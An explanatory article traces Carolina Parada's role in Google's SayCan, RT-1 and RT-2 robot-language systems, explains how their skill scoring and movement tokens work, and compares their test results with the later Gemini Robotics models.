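# Carolina Parada and grounding language models in robots: SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2

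## Parada's part in the work and how she links it to Gemini Robotics

Carolina Parada heads robotics at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and presents its Gemini Robotics models, which control robots from camera images and instructions in ordinary language. In 2022 and 2023, before those models existed, Google's robotics researchers built three systems, SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2, which connected language models to what a robot can physically do. The papers show that Parada had a different role in each project, and a smaller one than her current job might suggest.

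### The spilled drink

A large language model (LLM) is trained on text to predict the next word, and it can also score how likely a given sentence is. Neither ability gives it information about the room a robot is in. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced SayCan, gives the example of a kitchen robot and a person who has spilled a drink and wants help. An LLM may well suggest trying a vacuum cleaner. A person could do that, but the robot can't if the kitchen has no vacuum cleaner or if nobody has taught the robot to use one.

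The suggestion lacks grounding, which means tying the model's output to the robot's abilities and to the scene in front of it. SayCan does this with skills, which are short behaviours with text labels such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". Each skill has a policy, the learned or programmed rule that turns what the robot senses into movements. The LLM can choose only among the labels of skills the robot has, so it can't answer "use a vacuum cleaner" if the robot has no such skill. SayCan also uses a second estimate to lower the score of any skill that is unlikely to succeed from where the robot is now.

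A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model (VLA), such as RT-2, is a VLM trained to output robot movements as well. RT-1, a much smaller model, also turned images and an instruction into movements, but it was not built on a VLM.

### From speech to robots

Parada started at Google in speech recognition. According to her biography in HRI's *Keynote Speakers*, for the 2024 conference on human-robot interaction, she was a lead on the speech team for seven years and worked on what became "Ok Google", the Google Assistant and voice search. She then spent two years at the chip company Nvidia, leading the camera perception team for self-driving cars. Since 2019 she has led robotics research groups at Google, whose subjects have included mobility, simulation, human-robot interaction and "embodied reasoning", a phrase used in the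 name of a Gemini model a year after the conference.

Jeff Frick, who interviewed Parada in December 2025 for Turn the Lens' *Carolina Parada* (2026), sees her work as one continuous effort to teach machines to recognise and respond to their surroundings, first through sound, then through cameras, and now with arms and legs. In *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, on Google's company blog, she told Meares (2025) that her interest began with science-fiction cartoons and the hope that something else would do the chores.

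Vincent Vanhoucke, not Parada, headed the department when the three early systems appeared. He discussed SayCan as Google's Director of Robotics in CSIS's *Helper Robots*, a podcast from a Washington think tank, and USC Viterbi's *Trojan Trio Make Waves at Google DeepMind* quotes him as Head of Robotics on the launch of RT-2 in 2023. Parada's 2024 conference biography lists her as an Engineering Director, and Meares calls her DeepMind's head of robotics on 1 April 2025, so she took over between those dates. She has since risen to Senior Director, her title in CES's *Carolina Parada*, the speaker page for a Las Vegas trade show in January 2026, and then to vice president by July, when she gave the keynote *From Language to Motion* (2026) at the RAISE Summit in Paris.

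### What the papers credit her with

SayCan has 45 authors and RT-1 has 51, both listed alphabetically, so the order doesn't show how much each person contributed. The appendices describe who did what.

For SayCan, Ahn and colleagues list contributions first by type of work and then by person. In the first list, Parada appears under one heading, for those who "managed or advised on the project", with nine others, including Vanhoucke. According to her individual entry, she was a manager and adviser who also had a hand in the writing and in deciding where the research should go. She isn't among the seven people listed as writing the paper, so her share of the writing was probably small. The five people who designed or implemented the SayCan method were Karol Hausman, Brian Ichter, Sergey Levine, Alexander Toshev and Fei Xia. Hausman is also listed as a co-leader of the project.

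*RT-1* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2022) lists Parada as one of eleven people under "Leadership", which the appendix defines as having managed or advised on the project. It does not list her under network architecture, infrastructure, evaluations, data collection or writing. The project did need management, since the team ran 13 robots for 17 months to gather the demonstrations RT-1 learned from.

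Parada helped manage SayCan and RT-1 but did not co-author RT-2. She was leading research groups in the same organisation when RT-2 was developed and may well have had some influence on it, but that is a guess based on her position, and it would not justify calling the system hers. She later took charge of the department that had produced all three systems.

### One model plans, another moves

In *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world*, Parada (2025) announced the first two models on 12 March 2025. Both are based on Gemini 2.0, Google's general-purpose model. Gemini Robotics is a VLA. Her team added physical movement as an output to Gemini, which already handled text, images, audio and video. Gemini Robotics-ER, the embodied reasoning (ER) model, is a VLM with extra training in spatial understanding. When shown a coffee mug, it can work out a two-finger grasp on the handle and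 a safe path for the gripper to approach it.

At that point the two were more like related models than parts of one system. The ER model was meant for roboticists who already had their own low-level controllers and wanted a model for perception and planning. It could also control a robot by writing code, and when it ran a whole task this way it succeeded two to three times as often as Gemini 2.0. According to the encyclopedia entry *Gemini Robotics*, a third model followed on 24 June 2025, a version of the VLA that runs on the robot's own hardware.

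*Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) made the division of labour explicit in September. Its example is a robot that must sort objects into compost, recycling and rubbish according to local rules. The ER model looks up the rules with Google Search, examines the objects and plans the task. It then gives the VLA one step at a time and estimates how far the task has progressed. The VLA turns each instruction into motor commands. Before moving, it can also write out intermediate reasoning, for instance that sorting laundry by colour means the red sweater goes in the black bin. Because the ER model passes only ordinary sentences to the VLA, a person can read each instruction and compare it with what the arm did.

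The planner can work without Google's own VLA. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a demonstration in which the 2026 version of the ER model calls the built-in navigation and arm functions of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, to fetch a bag of popcorn.

That version arrived on 30 July 2026 as part of Gemini Robotics 2. Earlier models controlled only a humanoid's upper body, for work at a table. In *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, Parada (2026) describes the humanoid Apollo 2 using the new VLA to walk to a table, pick up a watering can, carry it to some shelves and put it in the right bin, from one instruction. She acknowledges that the robots still need to get faster. Plans now span several minutes and hundreds of decisions, and several robots can share a job. The on-device model can adapt to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours,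 typically from fewer than 200 examples.

Version 2.5 followed just over three months later, on 10 November. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced it as the laboratory's most capable VLA to date, with gains in dexterity, reliability and safety. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) also reports faster learning. The new version kept the planner-and-mover arrangement. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, written for the Argentine news site AgendAR, reports success rates 30 to 100 per cent above those of earlier versions and trials at plants in Hungary and Germany, with humanoids on a Mercedes-Benz line.

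Google opened versions 1.5 and 2 of the planner to outside developers, while it has given the VLAs that move the robots to selected partners. Version 2.5 was not open to the public when it launched.

### What she has said about the earlier systems

Parada has said little about SayCan, RT-1 and RT-2, and she names none of them in her launch posts from March 2025 to July 2026. In the first post, she writes that "our previous work demonstrated progress" in generality, interactivity and dexterity, and that the new model follows a much broader set of instructions than "our previous models". She does not say which models she means, though a reader who knows the history will think of these three. In September 2025 she dates the effort to bring Gemini into the physical world from "earlier this year", and in July 2026 she goes back no further than the first Gemini Robotics. A company launching a product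 has little reason to dwell on its predecessors, so the omission isn't evidence that the older work had stopped mattering.

She comes closest to describing the path in her conversation with Meares. Her team had put a toy basketball hoop in front of a two-armed robot and asked it to do a slam dunk. Nothing in the robot's training had involved basketball, but it made the shot on the first try. She said the team had previously trained models for specific tasks and models to understand natural language, "but this was a step change". She was claiming a break from the earlier models, though she acknowledged that they came first.

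In the same piece she explains that the team chose "broad task learning", which meant training on a huge number of tasks and expecting generalisation to emerge. The usual practice in the industry was to train a robot on one task until it had mastered it. Google's roboticists had taken this approach before, in 2022, when Brohan and colleagues argued for training a single model on as wide a range of tasks as possible and trained RT-1 on more than 700. Parada was one of that project's managers or advisers, so she will have known the argument well. However, the link between RT-1 and the later team's choice is an inference from the RT-1 paper, and she doesn't draw it herself.

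In a 2025 interview with The Humanoid Hub, as retold in RoboHorizon's *DeepMind's Vision*, Parada said that ChatGPT surprised her team less than it did the rest of the world in 2022 because they had already been working with large language models inside Google. She probably had SayCan in mind, which dates from that year. She also stressed that "the same set of weights" now runs on quite different robots. RoboHorizon, not Parada, links this to RT-X, an earlier DeepMind project that pooled data from 22 types of robot.

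Judging by the abstract on the HRI page, her 2024 keynote was about future uses of foundation models (large models trained on broad data, including LLMs). She proposed that people with no expertise might use them to teach robots "new low-level skills and personalized high level plans". SayCan had also separated plans from skills, but the abstract doesn't mention SayCan, RT-1 or RT-2. No transcript has been found in which she names any of the three as the origin of Gemini Robotics.

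Her colleagues say only slightly more about the link in their technical writing. When the Gemini Robotics team introduced version 1.5 to other researchers, it named the first Gemini Robotics as the foundation and cited the RT-2 paper only as one of four examples of a VLA.

The designs suggest that Gemini Robotics draws more on the earlier work than any of these statements indicate. An ER model that gives a separate policy one short instruction at a time does roughly what the LLM did in SayCan, with the large difference that it sees the scene and does not have to pick from a fixed list. The VLA it instructs is the kind of model that RT-2 introduced. By the end of 2022, Brohan and colleagues at Google had already paired a planner with a separate policy by running RT-1 inside the SayCan framework on tasks of up to 50 stages.

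Of SayCan's 45 authors, 15 are also among the contributors Parada lists for Gemini Robotics 1.5, including Parada herself, and 12 of those 15 are on the list for version 2. Two of the 15, Keerthana Gopalakrishnan and Ted Xiao, explained the first version on the *Gemini Robotics* episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. But of the five people who designed or implemented the SayCan method, only Fei Xia is on the 1.5 list, and none is on the version 2 list.

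## How SayCan combines what is useful with what is possible

At each step, SayCan gives every skill two scores, multiplies them and runs the skill with the highest product. A language model with no camera input scores how well the skill fits the request. A second model uses images from the robot's camera to score how likely the skill is to work in the current situation.

### The two scores

The first score is p(skill label | instruction), the probability the LLM assigns to a skill's label as the next step of a plan. SayCan supplies a complete label, such as "find a sponge", and measures how probable that wording is as a continuation, instead of letting the LLM write freely. The label's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it.

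Ahn and colleagues put 17 worked examples before the real request. In a text-only simulator with about 50 instructions, the LLM both planned correctly and stopped at the right point 88 per cent of the time with all 17 examples, compared with 10 per cent without any. Small errors in the labels, such as a misspelling or "a" for "an", could distort the scores.

The second score is p(success | state, skill), the affordance. The psychologist James Gibson used the word for what a situation allows an agent to do, and SayCan measures it with a value function, a learned estimate of future reward. In training, the robot received a reward of 1 if it completed the skill and 0 if it didn't, so the expected reward equals the chance of success. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when an apple is in view and a low one when the robot is crossing empty floor.

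Multiplying the two follows from what the robot needs to know, which is the chance that running a skill will move the request forward:

P(progress) = P(success) × P(progress if it succeeds) + P(failure) × P(progress if it fails)

Ahn and colleagues assume that a failed skill makes no progress, so the second half disappears. They use the language score for P(progress if it succeeds). This leaves the rule:

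chosen skill = the skill with the highest p(success | state, skill) × p(skill label | instruction)

The assumption is harmless when a failed grasp leaves the sponge where it was. But a failure can also make things worse, for instance by knocking over a second drink, and the formula counts that as zero too.

After choosing a skill, the robot runs the skill's policy. SayCan then adds the skill's name to the plan, takes a new camera image and scores all the skills again. The loop ends when "done" has the highest product.

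### One step of the spilled drink

The team had to rescale the value function's raw values before using them as probabilities. For picking things up, the values were about 0.2 when the skill was impossible and about 0.5 when it succeeded. The team therefore set the affordance to (v − 0.2) / 0.3, where v is the raw value, and clipped the result to between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and no sponge is in view. The language scores and the first two affordances are illustrative. The last two affordances are the paper's fixed settings.

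| Skill | Language score | Affordance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| pick up the sponge | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| find a sponge | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| put down the sponge | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| done | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.002 |

The robot would try to pick up a sponge that isn't there if it used the language score alone. But a raw value of 0.23 becomes an affordance of (0.23 − 0.2) / 0.3 = 0.1, so the robot chooses "find a sponge" instead. Once the robot is in front of the sponge, the raw value might rise to 0.47 and the affordance to 0.9. "Pick up the sponge" would then score 0.45 even if its language score stayed the same. A separate rule stops the robot from repeating a skill it has already completed. Ahn and colleagues show the same reversal in one of their recorded runs. Their robot's full plan for a spill was to find a sponge, pick it up, bring it to the person and stop.

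Of the affordances used in the tests, only the one for picking was learned. "Find" and "go to" were navigation skills, and "find" involved no searching because the team assumed the robot already knew where objects were. Their affordance score was meant to fall with distance, from 1 at the target to 0 at 100 metres, so inside a kitchen it would hardly drop below 0.9. The printed formula omits the distance, evidently by mistake. "Done" had a fixed affordance of 0.1 so that the plan would end when nothing else was feasible.

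SayCan gave placing an object a fixed affordance of 1.0, meaning it always counted as possible. The team reasoned that the LLM could work out from the text that placing comes after picking. One passage in the paper mentions an affordance based on the state of the gripper, but the list of settings gives 1.0. The arm waited for contact with a supporting surface before letting go, but the score did not depend on what the surface was, what else stood on it or whether the robot was holding anything.

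The team also excluded unsafe episodes from the training data. Human raters watched videos of the robot and marked an episode as unsafe if the robot had collided with its surroundings. This is sensible for policies that learn by copying, since they could otherwise learn to repeat the collisions. But it left SayCan without any score for harm. Affordance measures only how likely a skill is to work, and a skill that works can still be the wrong thing to do.

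In *Towards Helpful Robots*, Google's own account of the project, Ichter and Hausman (2022) say two features of the design benefit safety and interpretability. The robot has a fixed list of skills, which restricts what it will attempt. Users can also examine the language and affordance scores separately, which helps them find out why a plan went wrong but prevents an accident only if somebody reads the scores before the arm moves.

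### Grounding a plan and grounding a word

Ahn and colleagues describe LLMs as "inherently not grounded in the physical world" and cite a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Bender and Koller asked a different question: whether a system trained only on text can mean anything by its words. They imagined a very clever octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages and starts replying in their place. It can send "coconut" at the right moments, but it has no connection to coconuts, so the word seems to mean nothing when the octopus uses it.

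Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five things that researchers call grounding. The octopus story concerns referential grounding, which is what makes a word or an internal representation about something in the world. They argue that some LLMs trained only on text may have it, because the people who wrote the text were in contact with the things they described. Similarly, most people can talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. They also argue that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. A model trained on complete recordings of what people saw, heard and did would link its words closely to sensations and movements, but it would still be learning from data produced by people's contact with the world.

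SayCan doesn't settle this dispute, because it leaves the LLM unchanged and attaches a policy and a value function to each label from outside. Whether or not "sponge" already referred to sponges inside the LLM, multiplying its score by 0.1 doesn't change that. Of the five senses of grounding, the closest is sensorimotor grounding, which ties words to sensing and movement, although SayCan ties them to the labels rather than to the LLM's own representations. A successful run is therefore good evidence that the plan suited the kitchen, but it shows very little about whether the LLM understood the words in the plan.

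### The test of 101 instructions

The team tested SayCan in an office kitchen and in a mock version of it where the robot had learned its skills. The 101 instructions ranged from single skills to requests with many steps. For example, when someone who had just worked out asked for a snack and a drink, the robot fetched water and an apple. Three people judged whether each plan could satisfy the request and whether the robot carried it out, and two of the three had to agree.

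With PaLM, Google's largest language model at the time, SayCan planned correctly for 84 per cent of the instructions in the mock kitchen and completed 74 per cent. In the real kitchen, it planned correctly for 81 per cent and completed 60 per cent. The robot carried out about 88 per cent of its correct plans in the mock kitchen but only about 74 per cent in the real one, so most of the drop in completed instructions came from the robot's movements.

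To find out what the affordances contributed, Ahn and colleagues removed them in two ways. In one version, the robot took whichever skill had the highest language score, and 67 per cent of its plans were correct. In the other, the LLM wrote its plan freely and a program matched each step to the most similar skill label. This version planned correctly 74 per cent of the time. Matching can miss details of the request, because the program compares only the step with the skill labels. In an earlier trial of the method, the LLM wrote "find a drink" for the person who had just worked out, and the program matched this to "find a coke can".

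The gap was widest on the 11 "embodiment" instructions, which tested whether the plan fitted the robot's situation. For example, the robot had to put a Coke can on the far counter when it was already holding the can, and again when it wasn't. SayCan planned seven of the 11 correctly (64 per cent), against two (18 per cent) for the highest language score and four (36 per cent) for free writing. The sample is small, but the result fits the expectation that affordances help most with this kind of instruction.

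With PaLM, grounding raised the planning success rate to 84 per cent, from 67 or 74 per cent for the two versions without it. That is an improvement of a quarter at most, well short of Ahn and colleagues' claim that grounding "nearly doubles" performance. Planning errors fell from 33 to 16 per cent in the first comparison, which is about half, and from 26 to 16 per cent in the second, which is rather more than a third. Ichter and Hausman's claim that grounding "nearly halves errors" is much closer, if a little generous to the second comparison.

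The stronger claim does fit the results with FLAN, a smaller language model that the team used first. FLAN planned 38 per cent of the instructions correctly on its language scores alone and 70 per cent with affordances. Affordances thus added 32 percentage points for FLAN and 17 for PaLM, perhaps because PaLM already put the steps in a sensible order more often. Replacing FLAN with the stronger PaLM also made the robot more capable, raising the share of instructions it completed from 61 to 74 per cent.

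The published comparisons without affordances cover only the robot's plans, not how often it completed tasks. Affordances probably helped it complete more tasks, but that benefit wasn't measured. The language model's contribution is clearer. When the team gave the full instruction directly to the robot's learned policies, the policies completed none of the 101 tasks. Matching the instruction to the nearest known command raised the planning success rate to only 9 per cent.

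### What went wrong, and what helped

Ahn and colleagues attribute 65 per cent of SayCan's planning errors to the language model and 35 per cent to the affordances. They give the same split for FLAN, which made almost twice as many errors, so the figures are best treated as approximate. Many of the language model's failures came on long tasks, where it chose "done" too early and the robot brought only one of two objects. Vague descriptions such as "something with caffeine" also caused errors.

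SayCan also had trouble with negation. When asked for something that wasn't an apple, the robot might well bring an apple, because the word in the request made the apple's label more probable. The team tried chain-of-thought prompting, in which the LLM first writes a short explanation and SayCan then scores the skills with that explanation included in the prompt. In one of the prompt's examples, the explanation says that a person who wants something other than a fruit could have an energy bar. Google's *Making robots more helpful with language* describes a request for a snack and "something to wash it down with", for which the LLM's explanation interprets the second phrase as a drink. With this change the robot handled some requests involving negation, but the evidence is a handful of successes rather than a new run of all 101 instructions.

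A skill could also fail despite a high score, and SayCan added each chosen skill to the plan whether or not it had worked. After a missed grasp, the LLM's text still listed "pick up the can" as a completed step, so the LLM would probably favor carrying the can somewhere and putting it down. The affordance score for placing was fixed at 1.0, so it would not have stopped a robot with an empty gripper. High scores for picking may also have been less reliable because the value function came from a different policy than the one that moved the arm. The policy that moved the arm had learned by copying demonstrations, while the other was trained by trial and error, largely in simulation.

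*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up from the same robotics group, fed the results of each skill back to the planner. A trained detector compared images from before and after the skill and reported in a line of text whether it had succeeded. The planner could also receive a list of the objects in view. If a grasp failed, the LLM could then try again or pick another skill.

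The researchers compared the systems over 120 runs in the kitchen, in some of which a person deliberately made the robot's skills fail. SayCan completed 30.8 per cent, the version with success reports 48.7 per cent, and the version with both success reports and object lists 60.4 per cent. SayCan's total was low because of the deliberate failures. In those runs it completed 12.5 per cent of the ordinary manipulation tasks and none of the tasks with drawers or with driving between places. The full version completed 33 per cent of the manipulation tasks, 44 per cent of the drawer tasks and 75 per cent of the driving tasks. Feedback also helped in the undisturbed runs, raising success on ordinary manipulation from 50 to 75 per cent.

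In the kitchen, though, a person supplied the object lists. One automatic detector that Huang and colleagues tried there missed 28 per cent of the objects. On a separate arm at a table, a trained detector provided the lists and success still rose from 20 to 90 per cent, but the tasks were simpler ones, finishing a stack of three blocks and sorting items onto plates. The success detector could also be wrong, and the LLM sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't there, despite the feedback.

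Feedback doesn't let a robot do something it hasn't learned. Ahn and colleagues call the range and ability of the skills the system's "primary bottleneck", and Huang and colleagues reached the same conclusion after improving the planner. The SayCan team had described 551 skills, but its main tests relied on picking, placing and navigation. The team left out opening drawers because the robot couldn't yet do it consistently enough for long plans. People had spent 11 months with 10 robots collecting the 68,000 demonstrations behind the manipulation skills. A better language model could arrange the skills more sensibly, but improving the movements was a separate problem, which the group took up next with RT-1.

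## How RT-1 and RT-2 turned robot movements into model output

In SayCan, knowledge from the web affected only which skill the robot ran. The LLM's training text led it to prefer a sponge for a spill, but the policy that closed the gripper on the sponge had learned only from robot data. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) objected to planners like SayCan because the controllers that carry out the steps "do not benefit from the rich semantic knowledge" of large models. So the planner's knowledge of wristwatches didn't help the arm pick one up if nobody had shown the robot how.

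RT-2 is a vision-language model (VLM) trained to produce robot movements itself. It built on RT-1, which Google's roboticists had introduced in December 2022 and which already represented a movement as a short string of symbols.

### RT-1: one small model for 700 instructions

RT-1 is a transformer, the type of neural network used in LLMs, with 35 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It takes the last six camera images and an instruction and produces the next movement. An image network first turns each image, in light of the instruction, into 81 tokens, the units a transformer works with. A second step reduces these to eight per image, so the transformer handles 48 tokens at a time instead of 486.

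RT-1 outputs 11 numbers. Seven control the arm and gripper, three control the wheeled base, and one selects whether to move the arm, move the base or stop. The model picks each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks the next word of a sentence.

The team kept RT-1 small so that it would run fast. People took two to four seconds to do the tasks, and to avoid being much slower, the robot had to choose a new movement at least three times a second. That left the model less than a tenth of a second for each choice. Gato, an earlier DeepMind model with 1.2 billion parameters, took 1.9 seconds, so Brohan and colleagues tested a version of it about the size of RT-1.

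RT-1 learned by copying about 130,000 demonstrations of 744 instructions. The team also trained Gato and BC-Z (the design behind SayCan's arm movements) on the same data, so the differences below come from the models, not the training data. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Test | RT-1 | Gato | BC-Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions from training | 97 | 65 | 72 |
| New instructions | 76 | 52 | 19 |
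| Extra objects in the way | 83 | 43 | 47 |
| New backgrounds | 59 | 35 | 41 |

Brohan and colleagues describe the first result as a 97 per cent success rate on over 700 instructions, but they tested only a little over 200 of them. The 21 new instructions were new only in how they combined familiar actions and objects. For example, RT-1 might never have been trained on "pick up the apple", but it had been trained on other instructions with apples and on picking up many other objects.

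RT-1 eased SayCan's bottleneck. With RT-1 moving the arm, SayCan completed 67 per cent of its long tasks both in a kitchen like the one used for training and in one with a different layout. With BC-Z instead, it completed 53 per cent in the first kitchen and 13 per cent in the second.

The team also tested how the variety and amount of data affected performance. Removing a quarter of the tasks, which made up only 3 per cent of the demonstrations, cut average success under new conditions from 73 to 54 per cent. Removing about half the demonstrations while keeping every task had a similar effect, cutting it to 50 per cent. Variety therefore mattered more than volume, but it is hard to collect when people have to demonstrate every task on a real robot. The web offers far more variety, at least in pictures and words.

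### A movement written as text

RT-2 followed in July 2023. The team trained two existing Google VLMs, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, to answer one more kind of question: given this image and this instruction, what should the robot do next? The paper's acknowledgments thank Parada and about two dozen other people for feedback and contributions.

RT-2 outputs text, so it has to write each movement as text, using eight numbers. One signals the end of the task, three set how far the gripper shifts in space, three set how far it turns, and the last sets how far it opens. RT-1 uses 11 numbers because it also controls the robot's base, which RT-2 does not. The team divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and used the bin's number in place of the exact value.

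Brohan and colleagues' definition requires eight numbers, but the example they print beside it has only seven. Later in the paper, they give a complete example in which the instruction is "I'm hungry" and the robot is to pick up a chocolate bar: 1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255.

| Number | What it controls | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ending the task | Carry on |
| 128 | Position, x | Almost no change |
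| 124 | Position, y | A small shift in the negative direction |
| 136 | Position, z | A small shift in the positive direction |
| 121 | Rotation about x | A small negative turn |
| 158 | Rotation about y | A larger positive turn |
| 111 | Rotation about z | A moderate negative turn |
| 255 | Gripper opening | One end of the range |

These readings assume that the bins run from 0 to 255 and that each range of movement is centred on zero, which puts "no movement" at about 128. The paper doesn't give the limits of the ranges or the meaning of the leading 1. The other examples also begin with 1, and they are very unlikely to all be orders to stop.

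To turn a bin number k back into a distance, the robot's software needs the lower and upper limits of the range:

distance = lower limit + (k + 0.5) × (upper limit − lower limit) / 256

Suppose, for illustration, that the gripper can shift by up to 10 centimetres either way in one step. Each bin is then about 0.08 centimetres wide. Bin 136 means a shift of about +0.66 centimetres, and bin 124 means a shift of about −0.27 centimetres. The robot makes the small movement, takes a new picture and queries the model again.

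PaLI-X already had a separate token for every whole number up to 1,000, so the team used those to represent the bins. PaLM-E did not, so they reassigned its 256 least-used tokens to the bins. Neither model needed extra parameters.

The team reused the RT-1 demonstrations to train RT-2. Each example paired a camera image and an instruction with a string encoding the movement the human operator had made, and the model learned to predict that string one token at a time. Like RT-1, RT-2 learned by copying the demonstrations, but the movements were in a format that a VLM can produce.

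A VLM that trains only on robot data may forget what it learned from the web. The team therefore trained on a mixture of robot and web data, a method they call co-fine-tuning. Robot data made up about half the mixture for PaLI-X and about two thirds for PaLM-E. The rest was captions, questions about pictures and similar material, mostly from a collection of a billion images with accompanying text.

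A VLM could still answer a question about a robot's next movement with a sentence, which a motor can't execute. For these questions, the software let the model choose only among the valid action tokens. The model could use its full vocabulary for ordinary questions about images. The restriction ensures that the robot can execute the output, but a valid string can still describe a bad movement.

The largest RT-2 has 55 billion parameters, over 1,500 times as many as RT-1, and no computer on the robot could run it fast enough. The team ran it on Google's servers, which the robot queried over the network. The robot received one to three movements a second, or about five from a version with 5 billion parameters. The largest model therefore met the RT-1 team's minimum of three movements a second only at its top speed. When it ran at one a second, the robot had to wait a full second before it could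 correct itself.

### Better with new things, no better with old ones

The team ran about 6,000 trials on real robots. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of RT-1, the 55-billion-parameter PaLI-X version of RT-2 and the 12-billion-parameter PaLM-E version of RT-2.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (PaLI-X) | RT-2 (PaLM-E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
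| New objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New surroundings, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New surroundings, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

Training on a billion captioned pictures made no difference on familiar tasks, but it helped when something looked unfamiliar. In those cases, RT-2 succeeded nearly twice as often as RT-1. In the hardest setting, an office desk with monitors and keyboards, RT-2 still failed about two times in three. PaLM-E had a slight advantage because its earlier training included robot images that could resemble the test scenes, though not the movements that went with them.

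MOO, another system in the comparison, bears on the original complaint about planners. It uses a VLM to find the object, marks it with a coloured pixel and leaves the movement to a model of the RT-1 type. It did much better than RT-1 on easy new objects, with 58 per cent against 31, but averaged only 35 per cent across the new conditions. So there was more to gain from putting web knowledge and movement in one model than from having one model mark objects for another, though the comparison isn't clean because RT-2 was also vastly larger.

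The team tested the effect of size separately, using PaLI-X. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on robot data alone averaged 9 per cent under new conditions, well below the much smaller RT-1, so extra size did not help by itself. Starting from the web-trained model raised the average to 42 per cent, and mixing web data into the robot training raised it to 44. The 55-billion-parameter model averaged 52 per cent with the first method and 62 per cent with the second.

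Brohan and colleagues conclude that joint training helps whatever the size of the model. Their results support this for the large model, but the small model gained just two percentage points overall. Its success with easy new objects rose from 24 to 60 per cent, while its success against hard new backgrounds fell from 50 to 29 per cent. Each instruction was run between one and five times, so the two-point gain could easily be chance.

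### New meanings for old movements

The claim that RT-2 had "emergent" capabilities drew the most attention. Brohan and colleagues use the word for abilities that were not in the robot data but transferred from web training. They say they did not expect new movements to transfer too.

To measure this, they wrote 38 instructions and ran each five times. Some relied on symbols, such as moving a Coke can near a picture of a heart or the number 3. Others required a little reasoning, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, picking a healthy drink, or following "mueve la manzana al vaso verde" (Spanish for "move the apple to the green cup"). A third group involved photographs of people, including Taylor Swift.

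The PaLI-X version averaged 60 per cent, the PaLM-E version 40 per cent and RT-1 17 per cent. PaLI-X scored highest on symbols, at 82 per cent, and lowest on arithmetic, at 25 per cent. PaLM-E scored 35 per cent on arithmetic, which the team attributed to the different mix of data in its earlier training. RT-1 had no way to recognise Taylor Swift, so its 20 per cent on the photographs was probably luck, because there were only a few places on the table to put the can.

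In all of these tests, the arm picks up an object or moves it next to another, as it has done many times before. Web training adds the choice of object and destination. The same is true of the best-known example, in which a version of RT-2 was asked for something that could serve as a hammer and picked up a rock. The team had briefly trained this version further so that it wrote a short plan in words before each movement. It worked out that a rock would do, but it didn't hammer anything, and picking up objects was among its most practised skills. The example is also a single demonstration, with no success rate.

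The ability is real, though narrower than "emergent" may suggest. Like SayCan's LLM, RT-2 chooses among things the robot could already do. But RT-2 uses camera images to choose, so it can handle requests that a planner without a camera could not. For example, when told to pick up the bag that was about to fall off the table, it picked the right one of two bags.

RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, grasping an object by its handle, and reasoning through several steps. In a separate set-up, a smaller version that pushed objects around a table went to the correct object but couldn't control it. A pen rolled off the edge because the model had been trained only with blocks. Brohan and colleagues blame the robot data, which they think covers too narrow a range of skills. RT-1's developers had reported the same limit seven months earlier, so adding web data had not removed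 it.

### How far the limit has moved

Several items on that list no longer hold for Google's newer robots. In March 2025 Parada reported that the first Gemini Robotics could fold origami and pack a snack into a resealable bag. It more than doubled the average performance of other leading VLAs on a broad test of generalisation, though that comparison doesn't show how often the robot succeeded. The July 2026 version can tie knots with a five-fingered hand that has 22 separate directions of movement, whereas RT-2 had a single number for opening and closing a gripper.

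The newest figures on tool use come from tests of *Gemini Robotics 2.5* on more than 200 tasks in Google's laboratories, including serving food with tongs and transferring liquids with a pipette. A Chinese technology report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives results for some of these tasks. The success rate rose from 0 per cent for the earlier model to 52 per cent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush, from 0 to 93 per cent for closing the lid of a toolbox, and from 29 to 75 per cent for taking down a hanging cup and setting it on a table.

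Robots can now do things that RT-2 could not, but it is much less certain that they got there by the route RT-2 opened, from web knowledge to movement. More varied demonstrations would explain the sweeping just as well, and that explanation fits Brohan and colleagues' own diagnosis better. On its product page *Gemini Robotics 2*, Google DeepMind promises success at tasks the model "hasn't been trained on", but a new task can consist of old movements. The slam dunk that impressed Parada's team may have been such a task, since a robot that can pick up a ball and put things into containers has most of the skills it needs.

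Moving to a new robot body now takes far less data. In 2022, the RT-1 team tried to teach their robot to pick objects out of a bin using 209,000 recorded grasps by a different arm, made by Kuka. The robot never succeeded when the model was trained on the Kuka data alone. It succeeded 22 per cent of the time with only its own kitchen data and 39 per cent with both. According to Parada, the on-device model of July 2026 typically needs fewer than 200 examples to adapt to a new robot. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the newer model gets examples from the new robot itself, whereas RT-1 had no demonstrations of bin-picking on its own arm. The 200 examples also add to what the newer model had already learned from other robots.

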